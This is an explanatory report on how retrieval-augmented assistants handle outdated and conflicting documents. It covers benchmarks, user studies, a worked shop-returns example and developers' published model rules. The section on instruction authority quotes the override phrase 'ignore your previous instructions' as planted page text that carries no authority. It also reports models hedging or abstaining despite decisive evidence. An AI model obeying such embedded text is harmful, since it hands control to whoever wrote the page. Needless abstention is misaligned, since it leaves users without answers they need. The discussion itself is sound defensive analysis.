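Some document stores keep a file's text but lose its date. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) tested this with 568 questions about invented companies, such as a supermarket's current rate of food waste reduction. For each question, the model received a set of emails, chats and reports. One document contained the current answer, and the rest were outdated, false or irrelevant. The researchers withheld the documents' dates, though their text sometimes mentioned a date.

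With five documents, three small and medium-sized models answered 11% to 18% of the questions correctly. Choosing a document at random would find the right one 20% of the time. With ten documents, accuracy fell to between 7% and 11%.

The researchers then tried adjusting the answer as the model writes it. The model first estimates whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. At each word, the method compares what the model would write from each document alone, then shifts the answer toward the document with the highest confidence and away from the one with the lowest. With five documents, this raised accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, to 21% at best.

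The gain was probably small because an outdated report can answer the question as clearly and confidently as the current one. The method measures whether a document contains an answer but doesn't check whether that answer is still correct. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers did not check its grades against human judgments, so the exact scores are uncertain. Even so, keeping each document's date with its text is probably a better use of effort than developing a more sophisticated way to choose between undated texts.

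### What the benchmarks contain

Benchmarks for changing facts differ in what they ask a model to do:

- **FreshQA**, which Vu and colleagues published in 2024, has 600 handwritten questions about current facts. TREK uses 49 of them, all about fast-changing facts and all requiring more than one step.
- **SealQA** has three parts. According to *SealQA* (2025), Seal-0 contains questions that leading models of the time could not answer reliably, and Seal-Hard is a larger set of difficult questions. LongSeal gives the model a long set of documents, few of which are useful. Giving models more computing time to reason often brought no reliable gain. TREK uses 64 questions from Seal-Hard.
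- **HoH** has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents. Each question comes with its current answer and at least one outdated answer, along with the sentences that support them.
- **Temporal Wiki**, which Özer and Yıldız (2025) introduced in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asks about a stated year, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. The model reads an old or new snapshot of the Wikipedia page.
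- **Unified Clark**, from the same paper, joins dated news articles about a person or organisation into one long document. The model has to give every answer over time, such as all the teams James has played for.

The remaining 31 questions in TREK come from InfoDeepSeek, a set that requires several rounds of searching.

Choosing the newest document is a good strategy for most of these tests. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the distractors in LongSeal and HoH were older than the correct document, so a program that always chose the newest one would score well without reading it. Most FreshQA questions are about the present, so the newest on-topic page is usually right there too. A high score shows that a model can put versions in order, which the 2024 models in HoH often failed to do, but not that it can recognise when an older version applies.

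Temporal Wiki tests this to some extent. Özer and Yıldız gave models the full text of either the snapshot closest to the year in the question or the latest snapshot. Llama 3.1 70B got 83% of the questions it could already answer from memory right with the closest snapshot and 76% with the latest. On the questions it had answered wrongly from memory, it got 65% and 62%, and two smaller models lost 8 and 10 points with the latest snapshot. Wikipedia pages usually keep old facts and add new ones, but a new version of a law or policy usually drops the old wording, so relying on the latest text would cause more errors there.

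Both researchers also tested a method in which the model extracts each relevant fact with its subject and date, stores the facts as short records, and answers only from those records. On Unified Clark, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy to 76%, compared with 68% for ordinary retrieval and 43% when the model read the whole document. GPT-4o mini scored 69%, compared with 48% for retrieval and 47% for the whole document. TREK's structured comparison is similar but brought no such gain, probably because some of TREK's documents had false facts or false dates, which make sorting facts by date unreliable.

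None of these sets is built around laws, company policies or software manuals. VersionQA, the set of software and legal questions described earlier, is closer to the problem of authoritative documents, because an older version is often the correct one to use.

### Answer keys that expire

A benchmark's answer key can become outdated. When Hu and colleagues checked the answers to their 144 questions by hand, they found that changing facts had caused 86% of the errors in the key. In 76% of the errors, the answer had changed since someone wrote it down, and in 10%, the page cited as evidence no longer supported it.

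Scoring against an outdated answer key counts current answers as wrong and old ones as right. The researchers used the original keys to calculate accuracy, so GPT-5.4's 70.1% probably understates how often it was right. Outdated keys may also be one reason GPT-5.4-mini scored only 70.8% when given just the correct pages.

For most of its questions, TREK reduces the problem by telling the model to answer as of a particular year. "Current" in a question from 2025 then means the end of 2025, even if someone runs the test a year later. HoH instead compares new Wikipedia snapshots each month, adding a new answer when a fact changes and marking the previous one as outdated.

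An operator's tests of its own assistant can go out of date in the same way. If the shop tests its assistant by asking "How long do I have to return an item?", the expected answer goes out of date when the policy changes. If the shop asks whether a customer who bought on 20 February 2026 can return the item on 10 April 2026, the answer stays "no" unless the shop later changes the rules for old purchases. The shop can keep using that question for years, and can also use it to check that the assistant still has the old policy.

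### Policies A and B and help page C

The table below applies each cue to the shop's three texts. The correct answer is "no" for the first customer, who bought on 20 February, and "yes" for the second, who bought on 2 March.

| Cue | Text it favours | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest date stamp | Help page C | No | No |
| Newest policy | Policy B | Yes | Yes |
| Source | None, since all three are the shop's | Unclear | Unclear |
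| Repetition | A and C, which both give 30 days | No | No |
| Position in the prompt | Whichever the model favours by position | Varies | Varies |
| Purchases covered | A for the first, B for the second | No | Yes |

C has the newest date stamp and repeats A's 30-day limit, and both push a model toward the wrong answer for the second customer. Deleting C removes both problems, but a model that goes by date will still get the first customer's answer wrong.

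The only cue that leads to the right answer in both cases is which purchases each document covers. To use it, the model needs the purchase date from the customer and the sentence limiting document B to purchases from 1 March onward. If the retrieval system returns only the passage with "60 days", the model has to rely on the other cues.

Of the methods in TREK, filtering comes closest to what the shop needs, because the model judges each text before answering. But in TREK the model judges which information is valid for the year in question. For the shop, it would have to judge which policy covers an item bought on the customer's purchase date, and TREK did not test that kind of question.

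## What the answer should say

Once an assistant has worked out which version applies, it has to decide how much of the disagreement to include in its reply. It can give only that version, mention the old one as well, present both and say the question is unsettled, ask the user a question, or refer the user to the body that issued the documents.

### The case for each reply

The shortest reply gives only the governing version. This works when the documents leave no doubt about which version governs and the user is unlikely to come across the old text. Users seem to want chatbots to keep correct answers when challenged. In a survey of 299 US chatbot users (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*), 84% agreed that a chatbot with a correct answer should keep it when an outside source contradicts it, and 74% said they would trust a chatbot less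 if it gave way. But the respondents were told which answer was correct, whereas an assistant has to judge that for itself.

The drawback is that the reader can't see a wrong choice. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model by asking for the main legal basis for rule-making as of 29 May 2024. The correct answer was the Customs Act of 2023, but the model named the superseded Act of 1969, both from memory and with the right document in its prompt. A model can't mention a conflict it hasn't noticed, but it can always name the version it relied on. A customs lawyer could spot the error if the answer said "the Customs Act, 1969", but not if it said only "the Customs Act".

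Mentioning the old version makes sense for users who have probably seen it or will find it later. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) gives an example, a prompt for a system that answers lawyers' questions about sets of related contracts. The prompt tells the model to start with the direct answer in one or two sentences and, if documents conflict, to name the controlling one and explain why.

An assistant that has an old law and the law amending it should quote both texts rather than write out the amended wording itself. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which language models merged amendments into statutes. Their output matched the official text exactly in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments.

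An assistant should present both versions as possible answers only when the documents cannot settle the question, for example when two laws conflict and no court has ruled. The shop's second customer bought on 2 March and has 60 days under policy B, so giving both versions would be unnecessary hedging.

Asking the user makes sense when the answer depends on something only they know. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" (losses it can set against future tax) from a table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick one year and answer, and the answer looks plausible even if the user meant the other year.

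An assistant should refer the user to the issuer when only the issuer can settle the matter, as when a policy has no effective date. The referral should include what the assistant found. The prompt in *Inject or Navigate?* requires the model to reply only that the contracts do not contain the answer when they don't address a question. That prevents the model from inventing an answer, but it doesn't tell the user what to do next.

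### The CONFLICTS benchmark

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, proposes an expected behaviour for each type of conflict between sources, based on how a person would typically respond. Its benchmark has 458 search queries, with an average of 9.2 pages from Google Search per query. Two annotators independently read the pages for each query and labelled the type of conflict, then discussed any differences. A third annotator reviewed the result.

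| Type of conflict | Queries | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without alternatives or doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Put the up-to-date answer first; mentioning the old one is optional |
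| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source and answer from reliable ones |

The type labels depend on the pages as well as the question. "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" counts as complementary information, because the answer depends on the city and all the sources can be right. "How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage?" counts as outdated information, because the pages give 35, 37 and 38 depending on their age.

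When information is outdated, a good reply and a bad one can differ only slightly. One query asks how many people have been on the International Space Station. A reply that gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that "other sources" put the number above 260 failed because it presented an old figure and another figure as competing answers. The reply that passed gave 279 as of March 2024 and listed two lower numbers as "older figures" with their dates, which made clear which number to use.

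The researchers tested replies in several ways. In one, the model received only the query and the pages. In another, it named the type of conflict before answering. In a third, the researchers told it the correct type and the expected behaviour. Another language model then judged whether each reply followed the expected behaviour, and agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 examples.

| Model | Query and pages only | Model names the type first | Model is told the correct type |
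|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4% | 71.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2% | 67.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 75.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 75.1% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 68.3% | 76.6% | 89.3% |

On questions with a single correct answer, the models included it 87% to 92% of the time when given only the query and pages. So the low scores in the first column mostly reflect how the models presented what they had found.

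The gap of about 24 points between the first and last columns shows that the models could write the right kind of reply when told which kind to write. They were much worse at working that out themselves, and named the type of conflict correctly 53.1% to 65.3% of the time when asked.

Most of the gain from knowing the type of conflict comes from questions that don't involve old documents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, knowing the type raised the score on conflicting opinions from 36.2% to 87.9%. On outdated and false information, which the researchers scored together, it raised the score from 74.2% to 80.3%. The researchers read 40 of this model's failed replies and found that it frequently hedged on questions about outdated information, either expressing uncertainty or listing several possible answers. It did the same when the sources did not conflict.

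### A rerun with newer models

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues reran the benchmark in October 2026 on 406 of the queries, using the rest to choose settings (*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right type of conflict 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same queries. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%. It recognised 38 of the 55 queries with outdated information.

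The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write replies, and scored them with two judges. When the same model was the judge, 87.9% of replies followed the expected behaviour without any help, compared with 65.7% in the original study. The researchers think their judge was more generous. Telling the model the correct type raised the score to 95.3%. For questions about outdated information, the score rose from 40 to 48 out of 55 (72.7% to 87.3%).

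Having the model guess the type first was less dependable. With the original judge, this raised the overall score from 87.9% to 91.6%, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge the score fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Neither judge was given the web pages, so neither could check whether the pages supported a reply. In a separate check of the 202 questions with a single correct answer, between 91% and 93% of the replies contained that answer, whether or not the model had been given a type. An operator who adds an instruction such as "first decide why the sources disagree" should test it, because the benefit may disappear if the model guesses wrong often enough.

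The models did not use dates to recognise outdated pages. Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date from the pages they gave to 11 classifiers, specialised models that choose among fixed options without writing text. They also tried adding a rank showing which page was newest. Neither change made a significant difference in any of 22 tests. Removing the dates made no significant difference to Gemini 3.8 Flash either. The researchers think models notice conflicting values and wording such as "former" or "as of".

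Official documents contain less wording that shows they are outdated. The shop's policy A contains nothing to mark it as former, because its author wrote it while it was the only policy. A superseded statute is likewise written in the present tense. A model that recognises 38 of 55 outdated web queries may well do worse on laws and policies.

### Newest and governing

The rule for outdated information also assumes that the user needs the up-to-date answer. That is true for a count of countries or astronauts, but not for the customer who bought on 20 February.

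By the benchmark's definitions, the shop's three texts contain two types of conflict. Policies A and B are complementary because each is correct for its own purchases, so a reader can accept both. Help page C is outdated because it gives 30 days without saying that B now covers newer purchases. But CONFLICTS gives each query only one type. If a model classifies the whole set as outdated information, it leads with policy B and tells the first customer yes. If it classifies the whole set as complementary, it may treat help page C as a third valid rule.

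To follow both instructions, the assistant should lead with the version that governs the user's case, even if a newer one exists, and use other versions only to explain the conditions. For a question about today, this gives the same answer as the benchmark's rule. For last year's tax return or an old purchase, it gives the old rule, and mentioning the new one becomes more useful because the user is more likely to find it.

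Cattan and colleagues deliberately left clarifying questions out of the benchmark because they wanted one approach that would work for every type of conflict, so an underspecified question gets a combined answer. A combined answer is often better than a clarifying question for authoritative documents too. Suppose a customer asks on 10 April whether they can return an item but doesn't say when they bought it. The assistant can answer without asking for the date, because the return period has ended for every purchase under A, while every purchase under B is still within its 60 days. The answer is yes if the customer bought the item on or after 1 March, and otherwise no. From 1 May, when the return period also starts to end for the earliest purchases under B, a complete answer needs the purchase date or a rule that the customer can apply to it.

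A conditional answer is convenient when there are two or three cases and the user can tell which one applies. French corporate tax has had five rates since 2018, so asking the user for the tax year is simpler.

### What readers notice

Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether mentioning the superseded version helps people make the right decision. Such a test would show some people an answer that mentions it and others the same answer without it, then compare how often each group decides correctly. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found that the two features gave opposite advice on eating feta cheese in pregnancy, and called for studies of how such conflicts affect people's decisions.

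Related evidence suggests that people rarely catch an error by checking the source. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 21 people each reviewed three replies from an assistant helping with everyday choices, such as buying earbuds. In each set, one reply broke a requirement the person had been given, and another contradicted the web page it cited. Six people noticed the first error, and only one noticed the second. An answer based on a superseded page would be even harder to catch, because the page it cites supports it.

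Links alone offer limited protection against wrong answers. In *"Can You Tell Me?"* (2026), participants answered health questions using ordinary search results, an AI overview or a chat assistant. They opened few pages, and more of them gave a wrong answer when the AI overview was wrong.

Explanations seem to help more. *Trust Me on This* (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers built from retrieved documents. They chose the reliable one in 165 of 300 cases when they saw explanations and in 84 of 300 when they did not. The explanations described how well the documents supported the answer, where the answer came from and how much of the question it covered. A sentence on why policy A applies is the first kind of explanation, though the study did not test conflicts between versions.

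Expressing doubt is a poor way to get people to check an answer. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment in which reference links led people to click on results more and spend more time on them, while highlighting uncertain passages reduced both. A customer who reads "the limit may be 30 or 60 days" might not look up the policy.

An unexplained conflict also leaves readers feeling that they need more information. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary of a product along with user reviews. When the two disagreed, the odds that a reader judged the information sufficient fell by about half. So an assistant that mentions an old version should say in the same sentence why that version does not apply.

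People say they want the information they need to check an answer. Respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) said a visible publication date was one of the things that matter when they judge health information. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) generally found sources useful, especially for health and academic work, but one said they would probably not want them because checking meant extra work. For a policy, the answer should show the effective date.

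### The side effect of asking

A question can also make the user less careful afterwards. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 180 people each worked through three decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three replies broke one of the stated requirements.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
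|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Replies followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They also accepted more of the correct replies, so the questions had a benefit as well as a drawback. Some of the difference may come from the replies themselves, which matched the preferences people had just stated. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people spending their own money might read more carefully.

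People most often missed errors in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those replies unchanged, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. An assistant that asks for the date of purchase and then applies the wrong policy makes this kind of error. It should repeat the date and the rule in its reply, so the customer can compare them without having to remember to check.

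### When a check is worth its cost

An assistant can choose between answering now and checking first by comparing the downsides of each. Checking here means asking the user, running another search, or referring the question to someone who knows. Let p be the chance that the chosen version is wrong, L the harm from acting on a wrong answer, c the burden of checking, and r the chance that the answer is still wrong after the check.

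cost of answering now = p × L

cost of checking first = c + r × L

Checking is cheaper when p > (c ÷ L) + r.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper about assistants that remember users' preferences, proves a rule of the same form. The assistant should ask when its chance of error exceeds the cost of asking plus the chance that the user's reply misleads it. The paper measures the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of an error, which is c ÷ L here. The proof assumes that replies are equally likely to mislead in either direction.

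The figures in the following table are invented to show how the rule behaves.

| Question and possible check | p | L | c | r | Answer now | Check first | Check if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is this menu called in my release? (ask which release) | 10% | £0.50 | £0.20 | 2% | £0.05 | £0.21 | 42% |
| Can I return this item, with no date given? (ask for the date) | 30% | £15 | £0.20 | 2% | £4.50 | £0.50 | 3.3% |
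| Can I return this item, bought on 20 February? (refer to staff) | 2% | £15 | £2 | 1% | £0.30 | £2.15 | 14.3% |
| What dose should this patient take? (ask a pharmacist) | 1% | £50,000 | £10 | 0.1% | £500 | £60 | 0.12% |

The answer about the dose is worth checking even at 99% confidence. The answer about the menu is ten times more likely to be wrong, but it isn't worth checking because a user who can't find "Preferences" will soon see "Settings". The third row shows why an assistant that has both policies and the date of purchase should not send the customer to the shop's staff.

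The same calculation applies to mentioning the old version, which gives users a chance to catch the error. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered no questions identified the planted error in 38% of the flawed replies. If a mention led a third of users to catch a wrong answer, it would save about £0.10 on average in the third row (2% × £15 ÷ 3), which is more than a few seconds of reading is worth. For the menu, it would save less than £0.02. The one-third is a guess, since the participants had the requirements in front of them and most customers don't.

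An error also does less harm when the user can correct it quickly. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this into a method called REVOIR. The model lists what the user might mean and weighs each possibility. It simulates the user's answer to a question, estimates how much that answer would improve the reply, and subtracts the effort of reading and answering the question. It asks only if the result is better than replying at once, after accounting for the chance that the user would correct a wrong reply.

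When simulated users could correct it, REVOIR answered more ambiguous questions correctly than every competing method. In a test with a small model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once corrections were possible. On household tasks, it met 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, even when a question would have helped. Real users may be less patient or less clear than simulated ones.

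People seem to weigh whether to ask a question in a similar way. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about ambiguous wording. When they did, they had usually acted first and then asked whether they had got it right. Asking afterwards is fine for a menu name, where a mistake is easy to correct, but it is too late once a customer has posted a parcel.

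The hardest number to estimate is p. The answer that named the 1969 Customs Act contained no sign of doubt, so the model's own confidence would have been a poor estimate. An operator can do better by testing the assistant on questions with known answers, such as the one about the purchase on 20 February, and using the error rate for each kind of question. The shop pays its staff to answer referrals, but the customer pays the postage on a refused return, so a shop that counts only its own costs will set the threshold for checking too high.

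### Declining to answer

When an assistant declines to answer, the user still has to do something, and a wrong choice can still cause harm. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) shows this with cars that receive warnings from other cars and must decide whether to trust them. A car that stayed unsure and took no action missed more hazards than one that was forced to decide. Declining helped when the car collected more warnings and then decided. The paper describes abstention as a waiting state, which needs a rule for what happens next.

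An assistant that can't be sure should likewise search again, ask for the missing date, or pass a specific question to a person. Replying only "I can't be sure, please check the website" skips these steps and may send the user to help page C.

Models also decline to answer when they have no reason to. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 62 errors by an automated fact-checker on claims that had evidence. In 56 of them, the system had all the evidence and still reached the wrong verdict. The most common mistake was abstaining despite decisive evidence. Adding a general instruction to be cautious would probably make this worse. An operator can instead specify what justifies a referral, such as a missing effective date or two current policies that both appear to cover the purchase.

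### Replies to the two customers

Both customers write on 10 April 2026. The first bought on 20 February, and the 30 days under policy A ended on 22 March. A good reply would be:

> No, I'm sorry. Your return period ended on 22 March, because you bought this item on 20 February and purchases made before 1 March 2026 can be returned for 30 days. The 60-day period you may have seen on our website covers purchases made from 1 March. I've linked returns policy A (30 days) and returns policy B (60 days, in effect from 1 March 2026).

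It needs both links, because policy A alone does not explain why the 60 days don't apply.

Three replies would be worse, each for a different reason:

- "Yes, you can return items within 60 days of purchase." This applies policy B to a purchase it does not cover.
- "No, the limit is 30 days." This is correct, but it gives the customer no reason and no way to check.
- "Our documents mention both 30 and 60 days, so please contact customer services." This is hedging, and the staff would only look up the same two policies.

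The second customer, who bought on 2 March, can return the item until 1 May:

> Yes, you can return it until 1 May. Items bought from 1 March 2026 have a 60-day return period, and you bought yours on 2 March. Here is the link to returns policy B, in effect from 1 March 2026.

The reply does not mention help page C. If the customer had written "your help page says 30 days", the assistant should have added one sentence saying that the page is out of date and that policy B applies.

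The worst reply for this customer would be "No, our return period is 30 days" with a link to help page C, because the link would appear to confirm the wrong answer. A reply that contains every fact could still fail if it opens with the history (the 2024 policy, its replacement in February, the help page and its new layout). The customer may stop reading at "30 days" and never reach "so you can return it".

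If policy B had no effective date, a referral would be right for the first customer:

> I can't tell which return period applies to you. We published a 60-day policy on 15 February, before your purchase on 20 February, but it doesn't include a start date. Under the earlier policy you had 30 days, which have passed. I suggest asking customer services whether the 60-day policy covers purchases made on 20 February before you post the item. Both policies are linked here: returns policy A; returns policy B.

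Here the customer learns what is unclear, what to ask, and what not to do in the meantime.

An assistant that searches the web instead of the shop's own store should also say how old its copy of the page is, if it knows. Of the AI search services that Chen and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's reported when it had fetched each page. With the others, the researchers could not confidently tell whether a wrong answer came from an old copy or was an ordinary mistake, and customers have even less information than the researchers did.

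## What developers tell their models, and when to defer to the operator's document

The assistant may not be free to give the replies suggested for the shop's two customers, because the company that built the model has trained it to follow certain rules and the operator adds its own instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their models. Few of these rules directly concern outdated documents, but several affect how a model should handle one.

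### Who may instruct the model

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI revises it often, and the current edition dates from 29 October 2026. It is organized around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this edition with the previous one and judged that the order of authority among instructions was fundamentally unchanged.

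In the edition of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions as follows:

1. **Root:** rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets and can vary by product or type of user.
3. **Developer:** instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, in other words the operator.
4. **User:** requests from the person using the product.
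5. **Guideline:** defaults that the context alone can override.

Web pages, files and other tool outputs rank below all five levels, with "no authority". The model gathers every instruction that might apply, then drops any that conflict with a higher level, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that appear to be mistakes.

"No authority" here means only that a text's instructions don't bind the model. If a tax authority's page contained the words "ignore your previous instructions", the model should not obey them, but the page would still be authoritative on when a tax return is due. An operator can have the right to tell the assistant which manual to use, but that doesn't make the manual correct.

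| Party or text | Can it instruct the assistant? | Can it settle the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop, on its own returns policy | Yes | Yes |
| A heating company, on another firm's boiler | Yes | No |
| The boiler maker's manual, found by a search | No | Yes, for the boilers that edition covers |
| A customer | Yes, within the operator's limits | Only on matters such as what they bought |

The two kinds of authority can overlap. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An old instruction file could therefore direct a model's actions as well as misinform it.

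### What OpenAI's rules imply about old sources

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German technology site, describes a new section in the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. The section, "Consider context carefully", addresses outdated material most directly and covers what a model takes from earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. The model should weigh the benefit of using such material against the risk that it is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

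An old policy in a document store fits that description, since it is a file and may be out of date. But the section is mainly about learning what a person wants. Newsroom America summarises the guidance as explaining how contextual evidence should inform the model's view of people's intentions and preferences. The guidance gives a model a reason to doubt an old file, but no method for working out which of two laws applies.

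Other rules apply to the problem only indirectly. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. The 2025 edition of its rules gave an incorrect medication dosage as an example of an error in carrying out a task. The remedies it listed included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to decide for themselves. That edition also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, "60 days" is a better reply to the second customer than "30 or 60 days".

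In August 2026, the company added guidance on false or unsupported premises. For example, a customer might ask how to send back an item "before the 30 days are up" when policy B allows 60, probably because they read help page C. If the assistant only explained how to post the parcel, the customer would still think the limit was 30 days.

### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to treat an operator much like a trusted employer, though not an unconditionally trusted one. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions inside documents and search results as information. It may raise concerns about an operator's decision while respecting the operator's right to make it, and it should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help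 with so that they can look elsewhere. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. When a manual is out of date, though, the two approaches lead to much the same behavior.

Anthropic also publishes some of its system prompts, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares two of them. In the prompt for Opus 4.7, since succeeded by newer models, Anthropic tells Claude to try a tool that could supply missing information before asking the user, to ask first only when it cannot answer without the missing detail, and to keep caveats brief. An assistant following this prompt would look for a newer edition of a manual itself, then mention the old one in a sentence.

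The comparison also shows how a standing instruction can correct for a model's outdated knowledge. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and gave the date of his inauguration. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because its training data ended too early and included his false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. If the company had kept the sentence for years, it would eventually have become false.

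In prompts published in late 2025, Anthropic told Claude to search, without asking permission, for anything that might have changed since its training, and to present the results without overconfident claims about their validity. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic now tells Claude about handling search results. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on.

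These prompts also don't apply to products that other businesses build on Anthropic's programming interface. If the online shop builds its assistant that way, the shop itself has to supply today's date, the instruction to search and the rule for conflicting pages.

| Published rule | Does it concern outdated sources? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: weigh whether context is out of date | Directly, though mainly to interpret what people want |
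| OpenAI: a later message replaces an earlier one | Directly for instructions, not for documents |
| OpenAI: retrieved text has no authority | By implication, since it concerns commands |
| OpenAI: be truthful about uncertainty | By implication |
| OpenAI: handle false premises | By implication |
| Anthropic: search for what may have changed since training | Directly for the model's memory |
| Anthropic: use tools before asking, and keep caveats brief | By implication |

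A published rule is also weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, that training may lag behind revisions, and that models can generalise in ways it did not intend. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. OpenAI notes that the scores make older models look slightly worse because the tests hold them to more recent policies. The Spec itself goes out of date, and a model may have learned an earlier edition.

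### An operator's outdated manual

A hypothetical case shows the difference between the two kinds of authority. A company that rents out water heaters tells its customer assistant to answer only from an attached manual, which the manufacturer published in 2022. The manual advises testing the safety valve once a year, but the assistant remembers from its training a 2025 edition that advises testing every six months. A customer asks how often to test the valve.

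One reason to answer "once a year" is that the assistant may be wrong. Its memory may be out of date, as models' answers about cloud services and disease outbreaks often were. The 2025 edition may also cover a later heater that the company doesn't rent out, just as a newer Python manual can be wrong for someone running an older release. The company knows which heaters it has installed, and the assistant probably doesn't.

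Predictability is another reason to defer to the operator's document. OpenAI defends detailed rules partly because a model has access only to the current conversation and rarely has information about a user's full situation or outside safeguards. Specific rules make answers to similar questions more consistent. If the assistant sometimes used the manual and sometimes its memory, two customers with the same heater could get different advice, and the company could not find the reason in its documents.

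The company is also accountable for the manual in a way that it is not for the model's memory, because someone chose the manual, can explain the choice and can replace it. If the assistant substitutes six months without saying so, no one at the company has made that decision, whoever is legally responsible for the result.

OpenAI also said in 2025 that it gives developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose business. That works when users notice the restriction. A customer who gets a clear answer from an old manual has no reason to complain until something goes wrong, so competition does little to correct this kind of error.

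The first reason to speak up is honesty. OpenAI lets only explicit instructions override its defaults on truthfulness. An operator who writes "Answer only from this manual" has explicitly limited the source, but hasn't asked the assistant to call the manual current. If a customer asked whether this was the latest advice and the assistant said "yes", it would go beyond what the operator requested.

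Harm to the customer matters too. An unnecessary valve test takes a few minutes, but skipping a necessary one could lead to a burst tank. The tests on medical reversals also showed that telling a model to follow the document makes errors more likely when the document is old.

The operator may have made a mistake, perhaps by attaching the 2022 manual when it was new and then forgetting it. OpenAI's models are supposed to disregard an instruction that they suspect is mistaken. The October 2026 edition guards against reading this exception so broadly that the assistant could set aside any document it disagreed with. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that follows instructions only literally, and also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise considerations that the person may have missed, and leave the decision to them. OpenAI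 applies the same approach to instructions from developers.

The new edition also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If the company tells the assistant not to use the web, the assistant should not have another program look up the 2025 manual for it.

### Answer, give the date, report the doubt

These arguments fit a middle course. The assistant answers from the supplied text, names its date, and reports the possible revision to someone who can fix it. For the water heater, the reply could be:

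> According to the manufacturer's 2022 manual, which is the one I've been given, you should test the safety valve once a year. There may be a newer edition with a shorter interval, so please ask us to confirm before you rely on this.

The company would receive a separate note with the manual's name and date, the passage in question, the suspected change, and the reason for the suspicion. The reason matters because a customer's upload of the 2025 edition is much better evidence than the model's memory of one. One note per document is enough, however many customers ask.

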